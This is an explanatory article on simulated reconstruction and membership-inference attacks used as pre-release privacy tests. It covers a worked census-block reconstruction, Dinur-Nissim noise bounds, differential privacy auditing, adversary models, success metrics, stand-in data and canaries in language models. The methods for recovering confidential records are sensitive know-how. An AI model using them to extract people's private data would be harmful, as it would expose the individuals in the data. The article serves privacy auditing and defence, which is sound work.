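# Simulated reconstruction attacks as a pre-release test of data leakage

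## What a simulated reconstruction attack measures

A simulated reconstruction attack is a privacy test that an organisation runs before it publishes anything derived from confidential data, such as statistical tables, synthetic records (artificial records drawn from a model of the real ones) or a trained machine learning model. The testers combine the planned release with whatever an outsider could plausibly know and try to recover the confidential records. They aim to measure leakage, which is what the release reveals about a person's record beyond what someone could infer if the organisation had left that record out. If too much leaks, the organisation can publish less, change the design or add noise, and then repeat the test.

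### Four ages from two rows

Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, invented a city block of seven residents and the table that a statistical agency might publish about it. The agency withholds any row that covers fewer than three people. Two of the rows it does publish are these:

| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
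| Black residents | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| Black female residents | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The four residents of the block have a mean age of 48.5, so their ages add up to 194. The three female residents have a mean age of 36.7, so their ages add up to 110, the only whole number that gives that mean after rounding. The fourth resident, the only black man on the block, must therefore be 84, although the agency withheld his row because it covered one person. The median female resident is 36, so the other two have ages that add up to 74, and both are younger than the man. The middle two of the four residents by age are therefore the 36-year-old and the oldest female. Their average is the block's median age of 51, so the oldest female is 66 and the youngest is 8.

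Garfinkel and colleagues used a computer to reconstruct the whole block. They wrote the table as 164 logical expressions covering each resident's age, sex, race and marital status, and gave these to SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Exactly one set of seven people fits the table. One solver took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop, and another took less than a tenth of a second.

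Withholding more rows helps less than one might expect. Without the two rows that count males and females, eight different blocks fit the remaining figures, but the four people above appear in all eight. A person who appears in every solution has no protection, even when there is more than one solution.

### Why noise alone may not help

The figures for the block were exact apart from rounding. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied what happens when every answer contains an error. Their database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether they have a certain disease. A query selects a subset of the people, and the answer is the number of 1s in that subset, with some noise added. In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) present the result for an attacker who already knows everything about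 each person except the secret bit, and so knows who is in each subset.

Suppose first that the attacker gets an answer for every possible subset, each with an error of at most α*n*. The attacker then finds any list of *n* bits whose counts are all within α*n* of the answers. At least one such list exists, since the true one qualifies, and any list that qualifies is wrong about at most 4α*n* people. A list that was wrong about more people would be wrong in the same direction (0 for 1, or 1 for 0) about more than 2α*n* of them. One of the queries counted exactly those people, and on that query the list and the truth would differ by more than 2α*n*. This is impossible, because both must be within α*n* of the same answer. With errors of at most 5 per cent of *n*, the attacker recovers at least 80 per cent of the bits.

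This takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> queries, which is impractical for any database of realistic size. Dinur and Nissim's other attack is practical because it asks about randomly chosen subsets, and the number of queries needs to grow only roughly in line with *n*. The attacker then uses linear programming, a standard and fast method for finding numbers that satisfy linear constraints, to get a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and rounds it. The number of wrong bits is at most of the order of (α*n*)², so the attacker recovers almost every bit when the error in each answer is well below √*n*.

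The √*n* arises because two candidate lists that disagree about *k* people typically give counts on a random subset that differ by about √*k*. Noise much smaller than that cannot hide the difference, and each further answer eliminates more of the wrong candidates. For 10,000 people √*n* is 100, or 1 per cent of the database; for a million it is 1,000, or a tenth of a per cent. It is also about the size of the error from drawing a random sample. An agency has in effect published its database if it answers about as many questions about random subsets as there are people in the database, and answers them more accurately than a good sample survey would.

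Cohen and colleagues point out that some kinds of query, such as histograms and threshold counts, allow strong protection with much less noise. But the attack has also worked in practice, when some of the same researchers used it to recover data from Diffix, a commercial system built to resist such attacks.

### Reconstruction, attribute inference and membership inference

Dinur and Nissim's attacker knew most of each record but lacked one field, while the attacker on the seven-person block knew nothing about the residents. Researchers also study an attacker who has a complete record and only wants to know whether it was in the data.

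| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The release, perhaps with general knowledge of the population | All or part of a confidential record |
| Attribute inference (a form of reconstruction) | The release and some fields of a person's record | The missing fields |
| Membership inference | The release and a candidate record | Whether that record was in the data |

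Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that the field lacks a rigorous, unified definition of reconstruction. Some researchers use "model inversion" to mean attribute inference, while others use it to mean recovering a typical member of a class.

Whether a person is in the data is only one bit of information, but revealing it can do harm alone. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

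An attacker who can accurately reconstruct a training record can also infer membership. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) show this in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* for an informed adversary, who is assumed to know the training procedure and every record except the target. If this attacker is given two candidates for the missing record, they can reconstruct the record and pick the closer candidate. The choice is correct whenever the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the two candidates. A release that prevents such an attacker from inferring membership therefore also prevents them from reconstructing the record accurately.

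Turning membership inference into reconstruction is much harder. An attacker could run a membership test on every possible record and keep the ones that pass, but with so many candidates, even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves that the method works if the false-positive rate is low enough. For 1,000 training records and an allowed failure rate of about 1 per cent, the construction uses a list of 100 million candidates and needs a false-positive rate on the order of one in ten billion. The attacker in the proof also designs the distribution the data come from. A model can therefore leak membership and still give a realistic attacker little help in reconstructing anyone's data.

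All three attacks depend on how much of the system the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters, and NIST's definition extends to full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, as a customer of a hosted model does. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Balle and colleagues give their attacker white-box access, partly because developers often publish their models and partly because a determined person can reverse-engineer a model that ships inside a product. These distinctions don't apply to published tables, since everyone can see them in full.

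### Correct guesses that are not leakage

An attacker can guess correctly about someone even if the release leaked nothing about that person. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, readers learn something about the health of every smoker they know, including those who never took part. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues do not consider this a privacy violation, because the study was meant to reveal facts about the population. An attack's raw success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the success rate an attacker could reach if the target's record had been left out of the release.

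According to *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026), Jayaraman and Evans found that many attribute-inference attacks reduce to ordinary imputation, which fills in a blank from general correlations between fields. By contrast, the attacks in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* clearly outperform baselines that use only the population the data came from, so the published statistics must be supplying information about the people in them.

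### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison between "with the record" and "without the record" into a mathematical guarantee. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census after attacking its own 2010 tables. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

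$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

One person's record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. A smaller ε means stronger protection and, generally, more noise. Many practical systems satisfy a slightly weaker version that adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. NIST describes δ as the probability of accidental leakage.

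The guarantee limits how much an attacker's belief about whether a record is in the data can change, whatever they already know and however much computing power they have. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) of the time, a special case of a bound in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026). This is 52 per cent at ε = 0.1, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and over 99 per cent at ε = 5. An attacker who was already 90 per cent sure can reach 96 per cent at ε = 1. ε alone does not cap how sure an attacker can end up, and it does not stop them from learning general facts, such as that smoking causes cancer.

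### What success and failure prove

The same inequality can be used to calculate a lower bound on ε from the results of an attack. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, and a membership attack returns "present" for 400 of the models trained with the record and 10 of those trained without it. With δ = 0, the inequality requires 0.40 ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × 0.01, so ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. Both rates are estimates, so a careful tester uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the first and the upper end for the second, here roughly 37 per cent and 1.8 per cent. This gives a lower bound of about 3.0 with 95 per cent confidence. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, either the proof or the code would be wrong. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses this comparison to detect violated guarantees.

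A successful attack proves that the release leaks at least as much information as the attack recovered, but a better attack might extract more.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. In the seven-person block, for example, someone using only the row on the three male residents (median age 30, mean 44) would narrow 317,750 possible combinations of ages to 30 and get no further. They might well conclude that the men were safe, even though the rest of the table narrows those 30 combinations to one.

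A release can violate privacy even when reconstruction is impossible. Dwork and colleagues consider an agency that publishes a random subset of its records in full. If the subset is small, no attacker can reconstruct most of the database, because the release contains nothing about the people left out, but everyone in the subset has lost all privacy.

Only a theorem can give an upper bound on leakage. Differential privacy supplies one, and a related guarantee, reconstruction robustness, directly limits the chance of an accurate reconstruction. But these theorems apply to the procedure on paper, and a programming error can void them without anyone noticing. They can also greatly overstate the leakage from a particular release. For example, DP-SGD trains models with differential privacy by clipping each record's influence and adding noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and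 Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that the standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model at every training step. A real attacker may see only the finished model. The true leakage lies somewhere between what the best attack so far has revealed and the proven limit, and where no proof exists, the upper limit is unknown.

### The steps of the test

A developer who wants to use such attacks before a release has six things to do, in this order:

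1. Define the adversary: what they know, what access they have, and how close a reconstruction must come to count as a success.
2. Choose the test data, which may be the confidential records themselves or stand-in data, meaning earlier, public or synthetic records used in their place.
3. Run the attacks and compare their success with the baseline.
4. Repeat the attacks on alternative designs and noise levels, to find out which changes reduce leakage and what they cost in accuracy.
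5. Check that the attacks were strong enough for a low score to mean something, for example by planting canaries (artificial or unusual records whose leakage is easy to measure) or by comparing the results with a theoretical maximum.
6. Set a leakage target, the highest attack success or gain over the baseline that is acceptable, and choose the noise that meets it.

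## Defining the adversary and what counts as a successful reconstruction

How much a simulated attack recovers depends heavily on the attacker the tester assumes and on the rule for counting a success.

### What the attacker sees

An attacker can see published tables and synthetic records in full, but access to a trained model varies. The attacker may see only the model's outputs, or may also see its final parameters or more. In federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, a participant may also see gradients, which are the adjustments to the model calculated from the training data at each step. An attacker who sees every gradient is the strongest of these.

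A test plan should list what the attacker has rather than rely on the labels "black-box" and "white-box", which researchers use differently. In *Attaxonomy*, a classification of privacy attacks, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) call an attacker who has the final parameters "black-box" and reserve "white-box" for one who sees the intermediate steps of training. Balle and colleagues call the same attacker, with only the final parameters, "white-box".

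### What the attacker knows about the other records

The informed adversary is the extreme case. In Balle and colleagues' definition, a developer trains a model θ on a dataset *D* with an algorithm *A*. The target is one record *z*, and *D*₋ is the rest of the dataset. The informed adversary has:

- every record in *D*₋
- the parameters of the released model θ
- the training algorithm *A*, with settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps
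- optionally, some side knowledge about *z*.

The attacker uses these to produce a guess, *ẑ*. If training is deterministic, this attacker can always tell which of two candidates was in the training data by training a model with each and checking which model matches θ.

Hardly any real attacker knows this much, and Balle and colleagues themselves call the adversary unrealistic, but they give two reasons for assuming it. A defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones, and differential privacy already implicitly assumes the same attacker, since it compares two datasets that differ in a single record. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) puts a condition on the first reason: a limit on the informed adversary carries over to less informed ones if the records are independent of each other, unlike, for example,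 those of relatives in a genetic database.

Weaker attackers know no individual records but know something about the population. They might have its full distribution, a sample from it, a rough approximation such as last year's statistics, or just the names and types of the columns.

### What the attacker knows about the target

Attackers often know part of the target's record already, such as the person's age, sex and postcode. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock's *SoK* on synthetic tabular data measured how much this helps by attacking synthetic and de-identified versions of Adult, a US census dataset common in machine learning research, and scoring the attacks from 0 to 100. An attacker who knew three fields scored 12.5, one who knew six scored 28.0, and one who knew ten scored 30.7.

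Which fields the attacker knew affected the score more than the last four additions did. In a separate comparison with six known fields, an attacker who knew facts about work, such as a person's hours, scored 27.8, against 24.2 for one who knew demographic facts. On a health dataset, demographic facts were more useful. A tester can't tell in advance which set of known fields is most dangerous, so they should try several.

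### How much computing power the attacker has

Computing power limits what a simulated attack can try, because the attack has to finish. An informed adversary who lacks one field with eight possible values can train eight models, one for each value, and see which comes closest to the released model. An adversary who lacks an image can't do this, because an image has far too many possible values.

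Balle and colleagues instead trained thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the target, then trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. They needed about 8,000 shadow models for images of handwritten digits, and about 10,000 for small colour photographs, before the average reconstruction was good enough to count as a success. When they doubled the size of the model under attack from about 50,000 parameters to 100,000, the second network grew from 226 million to over 400 million. A failed attack on a large model may therefore reflect the tester's limited computing resources more than the model's resistance to reconstruction.

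### The case for weaker attackers

Cummings and colleagues argue that the informed adversary is often far too strong to be useful for choosing a privacy setting. Their example is a set of synthetic records, protected by differential privacy, that Israel's Ministry of Health released in February 2024 to represent about 166,000 births in 2014. Each record gives the month of birth, the mother's age, how many live births she has had, the week of gestation, and the baby's sex and weight. The Ministry used ε = 9.98. At that value, the guarantee would allow an informed adversary who starts with even odds to be right about membership more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the Ministry can learn almost nothing from this bound about the risk to mothers.

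Cummings and colleagues describe three attackers who might plausibly want the data:

| Attacker | What they know already | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| One of Israel's four health organisations | Complete records for its own members | The records of everyone else |
| A chain of baby shops | Some fields, such as the baby's sex and date of birth, from purchases | Other fields, such as how many children the mother has had |
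| A curious individual | No records | To find or reconstruct the record of a neighbour, or of anyone |

All three attackers also have the statistics the Ministry published earlier, but none has the model that generated the synthetic records. Each is compared with the same attacker without the release. The release's designers capped ε at 10 because earlier releases elsewhere had used similar values. Cummings and colleagues point out that the designers could have run or analysed these attacks and told the people involved what ε = 9.98 meant for each attack.

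In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) agree that many organisations use values of ε at which the worst-case guarantee is nearly meaningless. These organisations then cite the failure of realistic attacks as evidence of safety, but Swanberg and colleagues distrust this evidence because a better attack could overturn it. They instead calculate limits on what an attacker weaker than the worst case can achieve, using ε and the attacker's chance of success before seeing the release.

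In one experiment, an attacker tried to recover the sex of 100 people from noisy tables with ε = 1, already knowing every other field in their records. The attacker was right for 65 per cent of them, compared with 56 per cent from prior knowledge alone. The calculated upper limit on the attacker's accuracy, at 95 per cent confidence, was 84 per cent. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 65 and 84 per cent a better attack could close.

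Developers have good reason to use both kinds of attacker. If a developer can prove a limit on what the informed adversary can reconstruct, they have little need to guess what real attackers know. But a success by the informed adversary doesn't show that a real attacker, such as a chain of baby shops, could do the same. The *SoK* on attacks against machine learning models leaves Balle and colleagues' attack out of its comparison because the attack's setting is too unlike the common ones.

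### Error functions and thresholds

The tester also needs a rule for deciding when a guess is close enough. An error function ℓ(*z*, *ẑ*) measures how far the guess is from the true record, and the attack succeeds if the error is at most some threshold η. For a diagnosis or a religion, the natural choice is to require an exact match, with an error of 0 if the guess is right and 1 if wrong. For an age, the tester might accept a guess in the next age band.

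Successful reconstruction is harder to define for images. Balle and colleagues mainly use the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. They also try a measure trained on human judgements of similarity, and a third that checks whether an accurate image classifier gives similar predictions for both images. On the handwritten digits, a small pixel error generally meant similar predictions, but the reverse didn't hold, because the classifier can give similar predictions for two quite different images.

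No single measure of reconstruction error suits every purpose. A reconstructed photograph of a car can violate someone's privacy if the number plate is right, even though the background is wrong and the average pixel error may be large. Balle and colleagues call the choice of error function and threshold a "policy question", and say the threshold should mark the least leakage that would cause significant harm to the person.

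If the attacker has no particular target, the tester must also decide which record to compare the guess with. Cummings and colleagues consider two options for their curious individual. Comparing the guess with the closest record in the dataset measures the risk to the most exposed person, while comparing it with a randomly chosen record measures the risk to an average person. In a large dataset, the first test is much easier for an attacker to pass, because almost any plausible guess will resemble somebody's record.

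### The nearest-neighbour rule

For images, Balle and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful only if it is closer to the target than every image the attacker already had, including both the known training images and the substitutes used for shadow models. This rule is strict, because a real attacker wouldn't know which of their images was closest to the target.

They averaged this distance over 1,000 targets and used the average as the threshold. It came to 0.0232 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.0291 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The threshold separates the attackers they tried quite sharply:

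| Attacker | Mean squared error, MNIST | Mean squared error, CIFAR-10 | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the final parameters and the initial ones | 0.0089 | 0.0049 | Yes |
| Sees only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 | Yes |
| Doesn't know the initial parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 | No |
| *Threshold* | *0.0232* | *0.0291* | |

The attack still worked when the attacker could not see the final parameters and had only the model's raw scores for 200 images on MNIST or 500 on CIFAR-10. It failed when the attacker did not know the random starting parameters, and on MNIST even five million shadow models with varied starting points did not help. A developer can easily lose this protection by publishing code with a fixed random seed or by fine-tuning a public model.

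Balle and colleagues reason that a reconstruction below the threshold must contain information about the target that came from the model. This is plausible but not certain, because a blend of several known images can be closer to the target than any one of them. The tester can check for this by repeating the attack on a model trained without the target. The threshold is also an average, so a reconstruction can fall below it even if the attacker already had an image closer to that particular target. Checking whether each reconstruction is closer to its target than any image the attacker already had would solve this problem.

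### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose that 100 people in a dataset of 1,000 have a disease. An attacker who guesses that nobody has it is right 90 per cent of the time and has learned nothing. The *SoK* on synthetic data corrects for this with a rarity-weighted score, in which a correct guess earns more if the value is rare:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_i = x_i]\cdot n/\text{count}(x_i)}{\sum_i n/\text{count}(x_i)}$$

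Here *xᵢ* is person *i*'s true value, *x̂ᵢ* is the guess, *n* is the number of training records, and count(*xᵢ*) is the number of those records with that value. For the people in the training data, the score is the percentage of correct guesses for each value, averaged over the values. The attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right about all of the healthy people and none of the sick, and scores 50. An attacker who is right about 810 of the 900 healthy people and 50 of the 100 sick people has a lower raw accuracy, 86 per cent, but scores 70. With *C* possible values, always guessing the most common value scores 100/*C*.

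The weighting deals with lazy guesses but not with informed ones. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues ran an attack that never uses the release, so none of its success can be leakage. The attack trains a classifier on public records and uses it to predict the missing field from the known ones. It correctly guessed people's race (eight categories) 81 per cent of the time in a census dataset, and their ethnicity (two categories) 73 per cent of the time in Texas hospital records.

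### Comparing people inside and outside the data

Golob and colleagues separate leakage from informed guessing by running the same attack on two groups from the same population, one whose records were used to generate the release and one whose records were not. The attacker's general knowledge helps equally with both groups, so apart from sampling error, a higher score on the first group must come from the use of its records.

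One test used 1,000 rows of the Adult data, and the attacker knew every field except whether a person's income was high or low. The attacker trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the release and used it to guess each target's income. The rarity-weighted score, averaged over all the methods of producing the release, was 67.0 for people in the data and 61.5 for people outside it. Random guessing scores 50. Of the 17 points above chance, 11.5 came from patterns that hold for everyone and only 5.5 from leakage.

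Such an average can hide large differences between methods. In a related test on the same data, two synthetic-data generators scored almost the same on outsiders (72.1 and 72.9), but the gap was 1.6 points for one and 13.5 for the other. A gap can also be noise. A third generator's 2.3-point gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even a gap of zero doesn't show that everyone is safe, because a few badly exposed people barely change the average.

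Golob and colleagues keep the raw score because a person whose income an attacker can work out may be harmed whether or not their record was in the data. The gap shows whether the release leaked information from that person's record, which a developer can fix by adding noise or changing the design.

### Success probability or advantage

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues turn the same comparison into a general measure, which they call reconstruction advantage. Let *Z*₁ be the target and *Z*₀ another record drawn at random from the same population. *M* is the procedure that produces the release, *R* is the attack, and *a*(*Z*₁) is what the attacker already knows about the target. The advantage is

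$$\Pr\big[\ell(Z_1, R(M(D_-\cup\{Z_1\}), a(Z_1))) \le \eta\big] - \Pr\big[\ell(Z_1, R(M(D_-\cup\{Z_0\}), a(Z_1))) \le \eta\big].$$

The attack's advantage is its success probability when the target's record is in the data, minus its success probability against the same target when someone else's record replaces it. An advantage of zero or less means that taking part did not expose the target to this attack. For membership inference, the advantage is essentially the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

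Their main objection to using success probability alone is that it counts correct guesses the attacker could have made without the release. An attack that declares everyone a member identifies every member correctly, so its success probability is 1, but its advantage is 0. The attack that filled in race and ethnicity from public data also has an advantage of 0. A developer who treated its 81 per cent success rate as leakage would add noise and lose accuracy without making the attack less successful.

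Success probability also rises when the tester loosens the threshold. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues attacked a noisy total of weekly working hours, with each person's hours between 0 and 100. With a threshold of 100 hours, every guess counts as correct, so the success probability is 1 however much noise the release contains. They tried thresholds of 0, 40, 80 and 100 hours. The advantage was largest at 40 and fell at higher thresholds, because success became easy even without the target's record.

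The choice of baseline also matters, and is central to the dispute over the US Census Bureau's attack on its own tables. Balle and colleagues compare an attack with the best single guess possible without the release. Swanberg and colleagues warn that this comparison can hide a leak. Suppose 1 per cent of users have the same popular password. An attacker who always guesses that password is right 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who extracts rare passwords from the model for 1 per cent of users is right equally often, but only this second attacker has learned anything from the model. Reconstruction advantage distinguishes the two because the second attacker's guesses would almost never be right about people whose records were left out of the training data.

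Guerra-Balboa and colleagues still accept success probability as a measure where the attacker could succeed only because the record was in the data. If the secret is a random nine-digit number, for example, the baseline is one in a billion, so success probability and advantage are practically the same. Success probability also takes less computation to estimate, since it needs no second run without the target. An attack's advantage can never exceed its success probability, so a low success rate is enough to show that this particular attack gained little.

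Advantage also doesn't account for the attacker's baseline success rate. If one release raises an attacker's success from 2 to 12 per cent and another raises it from 85 to 95 per cent, the advantage is 0.10 in both cases. But the first release makes the attacker six times as likely to be right, while the second removes two-thirds of the attacker's errors. Swanberg and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, (after − before)/(1 − before). This gives 0.10 for the first release and 0.67 for the second, whereas a simple ratio of the success rates would rank the first as worse. If a developer reports the success rates both with and without the target's record, readers can calculate any of these measures.

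## Choosing the data for the test

A simulated attack needs records to recover, and the tester has to know their true values in order to score the guesses. There are four places to get such records:

| Source | What it measures well | Why the result may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The real data, under restricted access | Leakage from the planned release itself, including its rarest records | The next edition will contain other people and perhaps other fields |
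| An earlier edition of the same data | Leakage from similar people and mostly the same fields | Changed questions, new categories, a changed population |
| Public data of a similar kind | Differences between designs, in a test that outsiders can repeat | A different number of fields, different duplicates, fewer rare records |
| Synthetic data | Whether the attack code works at all | Missing rare records and weakened links between fields |

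The real data give the most relevant result, but usually few people are allowed to see them. Attack developers can write and debug their code on synthetic records, then ask authorised staff to run it on the real ones. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a similar service at the US Census Bureau. Researchers run their programs on a synthetic version of a survey, Bureau staff rerun them on the confidential version, and the output goes through a disclosure review.

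An earlier edition of a dataset has most of the same fields and quirks as the new one, which is why the Census Bureau used its 2010 data to test methods for 2020. But the earlier data is still confidential, and testers can't use it to measure how much the answers to a new question will leak.

Public data that resemble confidential data are hard to find. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) used about 517,000 emails from the energy company Enron because they are a rare public dataset that was originally sensitive. Synthetic data are easier to get, but a generator trained on the confidential records may leak them, so the organisation should keep the synthetic data private until someone has tested them.

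### Where stand-in data differ from the real data

Rare records are often the most exposed, and a dataset used in place of the real one can easily lack them. If one person in 100,000 has a particular combination of characteristics, a random sample of 10,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. A synthetic-data generator that learns mainly the common patterns may never produce such a record.

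The number of fields matters because it affects how many people have a unique combination of values. Ten yes/no fields allow 1,024 combinations, so in a dataset of a million people, most combinations could be shared by many people. Thirty such fields allow over a billion. A test on data with ten fields could therefore miss most of the risk in a release with thirty.

Duplicates can change the result just as much. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on emails that contained four-digit codes. The model often reproduced a code exactly if it had appeared 16 times in training, but a code that had appeared eight times usually left only a weak trace. A public dataset with the duplicates removed would make a model look safer than it would be after training on real emails, where people repeat their phone numbers in every signature.

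### Mismatched data for training the attack

Some attacks need data of their own. Balle and colleagues trained shadow models with substitutes for the target. To test whether the substitutes had to resemble the target, they attacked models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using substitutes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories. The attack worked almost as well as with substitutes from CIFAR-10.

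The number of shadow models mattered much more. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10,000 to beat the nearest-neighbour rule, but with 5,000 the average reconstruction was already closer to the target than about 99 per cent of the images the attacker already had. On MNIST, reconstructions looked good with 1,000, although beating the rule took about 8,000.

A tester with few real records can keep them as targets and train the attack on substitutes from outside data. Balle and colleagues took substitutes from CIFAR-100, which let them use 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the known records instead of 5,000, and the attack still succeeded. They also suggest that an attacker who can't find similar data could train a generator on the known records and use its output as substitutes.

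This result doesn't show that stand-in data can replace the confidential data in the test. Only the substitutes came from CIFAR-100, while the targets and all other training records still came from CIFAR-10. Both collections also consist of small colour photographs, and may be more alike than, say, two countries' hospital records.

### Checking a stand-in against a protected sample

A developer can check a stand-in by running the same attacks on a small protected sample of the real data. The check could go as follows:

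1. Draw a random sample of the real records, and add extra records with rare combinations of values, to be scored separately.
2. Draw several samples of the same size from the stand-in, since the size of a dataset can itself affect leakage.
3. Produce a trial release from each sample, holding back some people as a comparison group, and run identical attacks on all the releases.
4. Compare the gain over the baseline on the real sample with the average gain on the stand-in samples.

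The developer should decide how large a difference is acceptable before anyone opens the protected sample. Opoku and Banahene propose this for a different purpose, checking whether synthetic data are accurate enough for a stated use. Under their rule, a candidate passes only if the measured difference plus its margin of error is within the tolerance. A failure doesn't prove the difference is too large, because the sample may have been too small.

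Small samples make the test less precise. Suppose an attack is right about 60 per cent of the time, and the tester scores it on 1,000 people in the data and 1,000 outside it. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the two groups is about 4 percentage points. If the difference plus this margin must stay within a tolerance of 6 points, a measured difference of 1 point would pass and a difference of 3 would not. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

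The margin is also too narrow if the records are related, as they are within a household. Opoku and Banahene simulated an extreme case, with 10,000 records in 50 groups and identical results within each group. The 95 per cent intervals that treated the records as independent contained the true value only about 10 per cent of the time. Treating each group as one observation fixed the problem. For a survey, the tester should therefore count households rather than people.

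A stand-in that fails this check can still be useful. If design A leaks less than design B on both datasets, the developer can use the stand-in to choose between them, but will need the real data to decide how much noise to add.

### Canaries

A tester can also plant artificial records in the real data and try to recover those. The tester knows their contents without looking at anyone's confidential record. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the method for language models:

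1. **Generate.** Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill in the digits at random. In a table, the canary could be an invented person, and for an image classifier it could be a mislabelled photograph.
2. **Insert.** Add the canary to the training data. Using several canaries, some once and others tens or thousands of times, shows how leakage grows with repetition.
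3. **Train.** Train the model exactly as for the final version, because changes to the settings can change how much it memorises.
4. **Rank.** Calculate the probability the model gives to every number that could have filled the gap, and find the canary's position in the list, with the most probable number ranked 1.

Carlini and colleagues convert the rank into a measure called exposure, which researchers still use:

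$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary}).$$

A nine-digit canary has a billion candidate values. If it ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits; if it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20 bits. A canary that had no effect on the model would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the most probable candidates first. When there are too many candidates to score, the tester can estimate the rank by scoring a random sample.

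In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the canary, 281265017, ranked first. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by a single digit. But someone who typed the opening words and always accepted the most likely next digit would not have found the canary, because the most likely first digit was 0. A determined attacker could therefore find a high-exposure secret that an ordinary user may never see.

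Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, trained on the messages of millions of users. Canaries that appeared only once or a few times had negligible exposure. Even one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which ranks it in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates but far from first.

### Designing canaries for language models

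Developers have often made canaries from random tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that this understates leakage because models memorise other kinds of canary more easily. They made canaries by appending a secret token to ordinary text, using a random token, a rare one, or a new one that appeared nowhere else. They then tested whether an attacker could tell which canaries had been in the training data.

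On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack detected 49.6 per cent of the canaries with new tokens and 4.2 per cent of those with random tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, it detected 28.2 per cent of those with new tokens and 44.2 per cent of those with random tokens. A tester should therefore try several kinds of canary. The choice of canary also affects tests of differential privacy. For versions of GPT-2 trained with a guarantee of ε = 4, tests with the best canaries showed that ε was at least about 1, while tests with random canaries established no lower bound above zero.

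Canaries that work well for testing a model may work badly for testing synthetic text produced by that model. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Canary's Echo* that very unusual canaries are a poor choice when the developer releases only the synthetic text. A model asked for ordinary emails is unlikely to produce anything resembling a string of random tokens. Meeus and colleagues instead begin each canary with ordinary text and give it an improbable ending.

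Mitchell and colleagues used a language model to write the canaries at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The results are odd but still resemble emails, and nobody has to look at the private data to make them. They made 6,000, inserted half into the Enron emails and kept the rest for comparison. To test reconstruction, they gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of a canary and had it generate the next 10. They then subtracted the number of successes on the held-back canaries as a baseline.

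The best temperature depended on the attack. Very random canaries were easiest to detect by membership inference, but moderately random ones were easiest to reconstruct. To test synthetic text, Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and looked for traces of the canaries in that model. This method found much more leakage than an earlier one that counted pairs of adjacent tokens, but much less than an attack on the original model.

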